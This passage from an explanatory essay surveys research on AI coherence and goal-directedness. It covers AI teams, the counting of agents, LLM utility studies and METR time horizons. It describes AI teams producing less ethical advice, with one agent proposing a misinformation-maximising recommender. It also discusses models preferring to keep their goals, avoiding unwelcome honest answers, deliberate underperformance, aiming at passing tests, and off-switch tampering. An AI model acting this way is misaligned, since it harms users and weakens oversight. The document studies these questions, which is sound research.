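A constitution can stop a cycle without choosing anyone's goals in advance. It might forbid the board from reconsidering a site it has already rejected. Roughly the same rule protects an individual with incomplete preferences. The board would reject B for A, then A for C, and stop. But the agenda would still determine which site wins.

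The constitution could instead have directors score the options, giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. In the depot example, every site gets six points and the board needs a tie-break. A scoring rule always gives a consistent ranking, but the ranking of two options can depend on what members think of the other options. List gives an example with fifteen voters and four options in which the group ranks *z* just above *x*, by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves *x* from second place to first and *z* from third to last. The group now ranks *x* above *z*, even though this voter preferred *x* to *z* all along and no one else changed their ranking. Members therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

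So a group can be coherent, but its coherence comes from its procedures rather than its members' rationality, and its goals may change if those procedures change.

### Are corporations like misaligned AI?

Corporations pursue goals without a single mind behind them. List even calls group agents a special case of AI, running on "social" hardware. Anyone who doubts that something without a brain could pursue profit has to explain why firms are so good at it. A group can also cause harm that nobody intended. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no court held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List suggests holding the company itself responsible in such cases, for example by taking its assets or restricting its operating permits.

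Large firms mostly obey human laws, even though they have more knowledge and resources than any one person and their goals often differ from the public's. This offers some reassurance about AI, but firms' obedience depends on several features that an AI may lack.

The most important difference is that firms consist of people. A firm can act only if some of its members do, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. In List's terms, humans constitute a group agent but usually only cause an AI to exist. An executive who wants to break the law has to find employees willing to help, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. Armstrong's examples show that people often go along with terrible plans, so this safeguard is far from perfect, but it doesn't apply to an AI that carries out its plans alone.

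Corporations also differ from AIs in speed and in how easily they can be copied. A board that meets once a month gives regulators time to react. A firm has to recruit and train people to double in size, and those people bring their own aims, while an AI needs only the computing power to run a second copy of itself. A corporation's skill at any task is also limited by what its people and their tools can do. People's success in controlling most corporations is therefore weak evidence that they could control a highly capable AI.

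These differences will shrink if firms replace their staff with AI. Levine argues that companies, states and militaries stay roughly aligned with human interests because, for now, they are made of humans. Once AI agents do most of the work, an institution's goals may drift away from what people value. A firm might then pursue its profit target without the restraint that its employees' judgement used to provide. Whether this happens depends partly on the AI agents' values and on whether those values survive when many agents work together.

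### Which unit has the goals?

A body usually marks where one human agent ends and another begins, but AI agents have no such boundary. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI speed up their home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses cheap helper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using nearby connections without permission, including a defence contractor's. The helpers no longer exist, and nobody can identify which AI approved this. The original and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen, and it isn't clear whether to include the helpers.

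| Possible agent | What it is | Why its boundary may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained network that can run as many copies | Copies with different instructions may work against each other |
| Instance | One running copy with its own task and memory | It may last only minutes and serve a plan made elsewhere |
| Team | Several instances, perhaps of different models | Its members may have conflicting goals |

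Arbel and colleagues conclude that an AI's goals aren't reliably attached to any of these. A cluster of copies may share one goal, or each copy may have its own.

Even identical programs can have different goals if the goal refers to the agent that has it. Suppose two copies of the chess robot meet in a tournament. If each has the goal "win my games", they are rivals, because "my" refers to a different robot in each copy. If each instead wants their model to win as many games as possible, they have no reason to compete, and one might lose on purpose to save computing power for a harder match.

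Armstrong's test can help if we apply it at each level. An investigator could stop one instance to see whether others take over its work, or give it a new instruction to see whether the rest work around it. If the same outcome keeps occurring, the team is steering towards it, whatever any one instance is doing. One instance's acceptance of shutdown is poor evidence of how the whole team would respond, as with the chess robot that has a copy elsewhere.

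According to Arbel and colleagues, the law needs to identify AI agents for two purposes. *Thin* identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. *Thick* identity picks out lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change. For example, fining one copy of an AI does not deter another copy that doesn't care what happens to the first.

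### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team of AI agents follows its developer's guidelines as well as a single agent does. If each agent follows them alone, we might expect the team to do at least as well, since its members can check each other's work. The study gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client on a problem that had led real companies into trouble with US regulators. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team of AI programmers built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

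With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. Single agents also refused more often, but excluding refusals narrowed the gap by only about a fifth.

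The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that was only preparing financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical. Agents with a broader view did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. One programmer agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation because false stories got more views. Another had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without comment.

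This case resembles that of the directors who replace robots that none of them wants to replace, since the team's output differs from what its members would produce alone. That difference doesn't establish that the team had a goal of its own, because the client or the task supplied the goal and a constraint was lost. To show that the team was an agent, Shen and colleagues would need to change its circumstances and see whether it still steered towards the same result.

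The effect also doesn't appear in all teams. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost closed in the sepsis task and in the consultancy, where it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. One scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other was bad at teamwork, partly because it couldn't send emails in the right format. Who reported to whom mattered less than the model, and changing it had little effect across 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 agents.

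### Making AI teams into corporations

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution to the counting problem. Their *A-corp* is a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, which would link each action to the human owners. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their own goals, which would give them a reason to share control only with AIs that shared those goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to be stable units with coherent goals.

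This is Omohundro's argument that competition removes irrationality, applied to organisations, and it has similar weaknesses. It assumes that AI managers can tell which other AIs share their goals, which human developers still find hard. Competition also removes a badly run A-corp only after it has made damaging mistakes, some of which may harm other people more than the company. The A-corps that survive would be good at keeping resources, but their goals could still be bad for humans.

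Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp would obey the law even if none of its managers cared about the law, because paying damages would leave it with less to spend on its goals. The threat of damages should deter ordinary harms. But a fine, like a fixed penalty for tampering with an off switch, may be too small, and it can't deter an A-corp that expects to become too powerful for any court to collect from it.

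## How closely current language models fit the model

Since 2025, several teams have tested how coherent today's language models are. Nobody can read a utility function off a model's parameters, so the teams infer preferences from choices, as Ramsey did with people. "Preference" here means only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran the test that most later studies respond to in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote about 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, in case a model favoured one position.

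This gives a percentage for each pair. To turn the percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

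P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *k*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed percentages.

Suppose a model picks a parrot over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a bicycle 69% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the parrot's mean must be 1 above the kayak's, and the kayak's 0.5 above the bicycle's. That puts the parrot's mean 1.5 above the bicycle's, so the model should pick the parrot over the bicycle 93% of the time. If it instead picks the bicycle over the parrot 60% of the time, no set of means can fit, because the majority choices form a cycle. So this kind of utility function can fail to fit, unlike a utility function over whole histories, which can fit any behaviour. Researchers usually check the fit by holding back some pairs and predicting them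 from the rest.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that larger ones fit the rational-agent model more closely. The largest models made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. A model that chose at random would do so in a quarter of them, since two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three options are circular.

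Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. This evidence is weaker because the prompt allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, so a model with a preferential gap, like the owner of the egg and the album, can't express it.

### Gambles, means and delays

Von Neumann and Morgenstern require more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, this lottery should have a utility of 1.

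Some of the lotteries didn't state odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democrat winning, weighted by how likely the model thinks each win is. For both kinds of lottery, the error shrank as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For lotteries without stated odds, the correlation between score and error was −0.68.

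An agent could obey all four axioms and still fail this test. The Thurstonian scale depends on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale depends on which gambles the agent accepts, and the axioms don't require the two scales to agree. The shrinking error across models is informative, but it doesn't establish that any of them maximises expected utility.

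Another test used 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings, to examine whether models value things as means to an end. If one starting point leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models were drawing on what they knew about the world.

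Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Larger models seem to plan less consistently than smaller ones when rewards are delayed. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months. A constant monthly discount factor fitted GPT-4o's choices poorly, but a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, fitted them well. The hyperbolic curve also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Human choices often follow a similar curve.

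Suppose an agent values a payment by dividing it by one plus the number of months until it arrives. The agent takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. But it values $1,000 in twelve months at $77 and $1,500 in thirteen months at $107, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. When the twelve months are up, it takes the $1,000 instead. An agent with one fixed utility function over dated payments would never do this. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, but their curves imply them if the language model always measures delay from the present.

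Two of their findings bear on the argument from instrumental convergence. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models ranked these futures lower the more the reversal would matter by their present utilities. That looks like a preference for keeping one's goals, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't indicate that the models resist changes. Larger models also tended to rank outcomes lower if they would give an AI coercive power, which counts against the simple view that models come to prefer power as they become more capable.

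### Performing the chosen task

A model that ranks descriptions of the world doesn't have to act on its ranking. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers carry out whatever they chose. The team includes Arbel and the two colleagues with whom he proposed the A-corp. In one experiment, each model chose between a task and a version twice as long. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, across 900 pairs modelled on the website Quora. In the third, it chose between two professional assignments and started work on its choice, across 720 pairs from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. The researchers stopped that work early to save money, but nothing available to the models indicated that they would.

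On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning further from an even split, with a correlation of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for assignments. So the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found in stated preferences also appears when models have to act on their choices.

Part of the trend may come from position bias. Some weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position, which can produce cycles whatever the options are. When Wang and colleagues excluded the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which is no longer statistically significant. For assignments, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance.

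Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model with cyclic preferences is incoherent whatever causes the cycles. This is a fair way to judge whether someone could exploit the model, since a trader who controls the order of the options could lead it round a cycle. But the loss of a crude habit, such as responding to the order of the options, is poor evidence that capable models develop more settled values.

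Many of these preferences were ones that no developer would have asked for. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably dislike. Based on the fitted scores, they would choose an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain these preferences, since developers reward models for doing dull work, but they had no untrained versions of the models to check this against.

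### Improving an option slightly

A language model's choices among a fixed set of options may be consistent without reflecting values that extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by changing the options. They took the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' collection of 510 that had a quality that could vary by degrees, and turned each into a seven-step ladder, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. A ladder about freedom of worship, for instance, might run from a ban on all prayer to full legal protection for every faith. After checks by people and another language model, they had 100 ladders.

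They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one fixed statement as the outcome improved. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome, so a curve passes only if it never falls.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
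|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

With reasoning on, a model works through the question before it answers. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 and mattered more than size, since Nano with reasoning beat the full GPT-5.4 without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models were not always more coherent. Mini beat the full model in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning.

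When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time with reasoning on, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. Yet it might choose step four over some outside statement, and then choose that statement over step five. Its preferences are then circular, because it also prefers step five to step four.

The test is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fall. Most curves were close to passing, and on average the nearest curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chooses the ladder's outcome, or never does, passes without responding to the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were nearly flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable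 trend. The percentages are therefore better evidence that incoherence persists than of which model is the most coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues found that failures were most common on some subjects people disagree about. With reasoning on, 89% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that models may be reproducing contradictions in the human writing they learned from.

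### One ranking or several?

Training on contradictory writing could leave a model with several consistent rankings instead of a single blurred one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven models with publicly available weights. In one task, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. The model gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A board of three directors, each with a consistent ranking, can produce the same kind of cycle by majority vote.

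The researchers tested a rule that holds whenever choices come from a single ranking with the same kind of noise added to every item. If a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. These violations don't by themselves rule out the fit that Mazeika and colleagues used, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others and can break the rule without any cycle. But no fit of that kind can reproduce the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

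Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which a model first draws one of several rankings and then chooses by it:

P(x over y) = Σ w(k) × P(x over y, by ranking k)

Here w(k) is the probability of drawing ranking *k*. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemmas, fitting gpt-oss-20b's choices took the equivalent of 3.9 rankings, while fitting Gemma 4 31B's took only one. Fitting Gemma's judgments of jokes took the equivalent of 3.1.

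If a model does work this way, two instances of it could make opposite choices, each following a different ranking. But cycles can arise without competing values. Chawla and colleagues also found them when they asked which of two American cities has more people, where only one order is correct.

The number of options matters too, because cycles are easier to avoid when there are few. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines models' choices about which of two moral principles, from a set of seven, is worse to violate. The weaker of its two standards requires a model to agree with some fixed order at least half the time on every pair, and the stronger requires 90%. Even the weaker standard is hard to meet by luck, because if a model's majority choices on the 21 pairs were random, they would fit some order only about once in 400 tries.

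Language models also estimate people's preferences, for example when a travel assistant judges how much its user would pay for a flight. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, flats and hotels, and found their judgments too inconsistent for any single utility function to reproduce. This is evidence about how the models represent other people's goals rather than about the models' own goals, but an assistant that acts on such estimates will make inconsistent choices too.

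### Preferences that don't motivate

Some of the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues fitted look alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. How worrying this is depends on whether the ranking affects anything besides the model's answers to questions about rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in some prompts and from the bottom third in others. Three other language models,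 which couldn't see the prize, judged which piece was better.

A maximiser should work harder for the better prize if effort lowers its utility. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6 but lowers utility by 0.05. The effort is worthwhile for a prize worth 1, where it adds 0.2 to expected utility, but not for a prize worth 0.1, where it adds only 0.02.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often judges preferred its output |
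|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks highly | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plain appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

Over 8,400 pairs, the preferred prize made no detectable difference. The models weren't doing their best, because a plain appeal for effort improved their work. The result near 50% therefore can't be explained by a maximiser that does its best for either prize because effort has no downside. The preferred prize still made no detectable difference when the gap in utility was wider or when the models could reason before writing the essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

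The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Harmful prizes did make their work worse, but this could be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a judgement about consequences. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They also mention earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and the requests they refused. So the preferences can have some effect on behaviour outside the questionnaire, but there is no sign in these experiments that they act as incentives.

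### Why the results differ

These studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use "coherent" for different properties, any one of which a model could have without the others.

| Property | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks fixed descriptions consistently | Mazeika and colleagues | Improves with scale |
| It chooses consistently among tasks it must perform | Wang and colleagues | Improves with capability, partly because position bias fades |
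| Its ranking extends to better and worse versions | Ajayi and colleagues | Often fails, with no clear link to scale |
| Its ranking affects how hard it works | Zhou and Ackerman | No detectable effect |

Random pairs of outcomes are often easy to rank because one is much better than the other. A ladder deliberately includes versions that are close together, where a small fluctuation can reverse a choice. GPT-5.4 could therefore rank very different outcomes with almost no cycles and still fail many of Ajayi and colleagues' curves. A ranking that predicts 94% of choices between outcomes may also play no part in how a model writes an essay.

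The risk argument requires a system's preferences to affect how it acts, not just how it ranks outcomes. A chess robot that prefers winning, but plays and plans the same way whatever is at stake, won't make a special effort to avoid being switched off. Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore somewhat reassuring about odd preferences that appear only in models' questionnaire answers, but much less so about the goal in a model's instructions. A direct appeal for effort changed the models' work more than any prize did, which suggests that what they try to do depends mainly on what they are told to do in the prompt. Such a model could still take dangerous steps to finish an assigned task.

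The newest models in these experiments are from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released more capable ones. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic has also reported the task preferences of Claude Mythos, a later model, but only along five dimensions, such as difficulty and urgency. Zhou and Ackerman left out the leading models of the time because of cost. Their null result and the failures on the ladders may not carry over to models trained for longer on extended tasks.

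### How far ahead models can work

Evidence about planning is more recent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly involving software, and records how long they take. It then has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly the form

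P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log t − a))

where *t* is the human time. The horizon is the value of *t* at which this probability is one half, where b × log t = a. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the model runs, so a model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

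The speed of the trend is better established than any single horizon. In a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the recorded times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

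Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

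METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

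A long horizon is good evidence that a system can keep working toward a target over many steps and recover from mistakes. The switch-off argument depends on these abilities, and a year and a half ago people could reasonably doubt that language models had them. But a person sets the target in all of these tests. As Levine points out, the time horizon tracks agency through behaviour without defining a goal or a belief. A long horizon doesn't show what a model would pursue without a task, or whether it would keep a goal after the task ended.

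A time horizon also can't show which goal a model learned in training. As in the CoinRun experiment, different goals can earn the same score, for example writing working software and making the automatic tests pass. The drop under a fuller assessment could mean that models aim partly at passing the tests, but it could also mean that they are worse at the parts of a job that no test covers.

### Measuring goal-directedness itself

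A direct measure has to get round the problem that every policy is optimal for some reward function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead how much likelier a policy is to come from optimisation than from chance. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One picks it at random from all possible policies. The other picks a random reward function and then a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. The score is the ratio

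G(π) = P(π | optimised for a random reward) ÷ P(π | picked at random)

In a world with ten states and four actions in each, there are 4^10, or about a million, policies that assign one action to each state, so picking one at random produces any given policy about once in a million tries. If optimising a random reward function produces a certain policy once in a thousand tries, that is about 1,000 times as often, and the policy's score is about 1,000. A robot that drives in circles still maximises some reward function, but it scores low if few random reward functions make circling a good policy.

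Xu and Rivera also use *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states. A policy usually has to work toward a distant reward to score well on these functions, so a high score is a sign that it looks ahead.

Calculating the ratio exactly is practical only for tiny worlds, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on equal numbers of optimised and random policies to estimate it. If the classifier gives a policy a 0.9 probability of being optimised, the estimated score is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. In 10,000 small random worlds, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state. High-scoring policies did this less often and tended to move to states with more ways out, which is broadly consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open.

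The step from these small worlds to language models is large. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every word fragment in a text, and others from only one or ten. A classifier could distinguish these kinds of training from the models' internal activity, even on a different set of problems. But learning from one fragment of a text doesn't make a model pursue distant goals, so the experiment is better evidence that such classifiers can generalise than that this one measures goal-directedness.

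Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it reads the outcome's description. In larger models, the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So a large model contains information about how it will rank an outcome, which a built-in maximiser would need. But the model may not use this information when it chooses. A stronger test would change only the internal activity that encodes an outcome's utility and see whether the model's choices and plans change to match.
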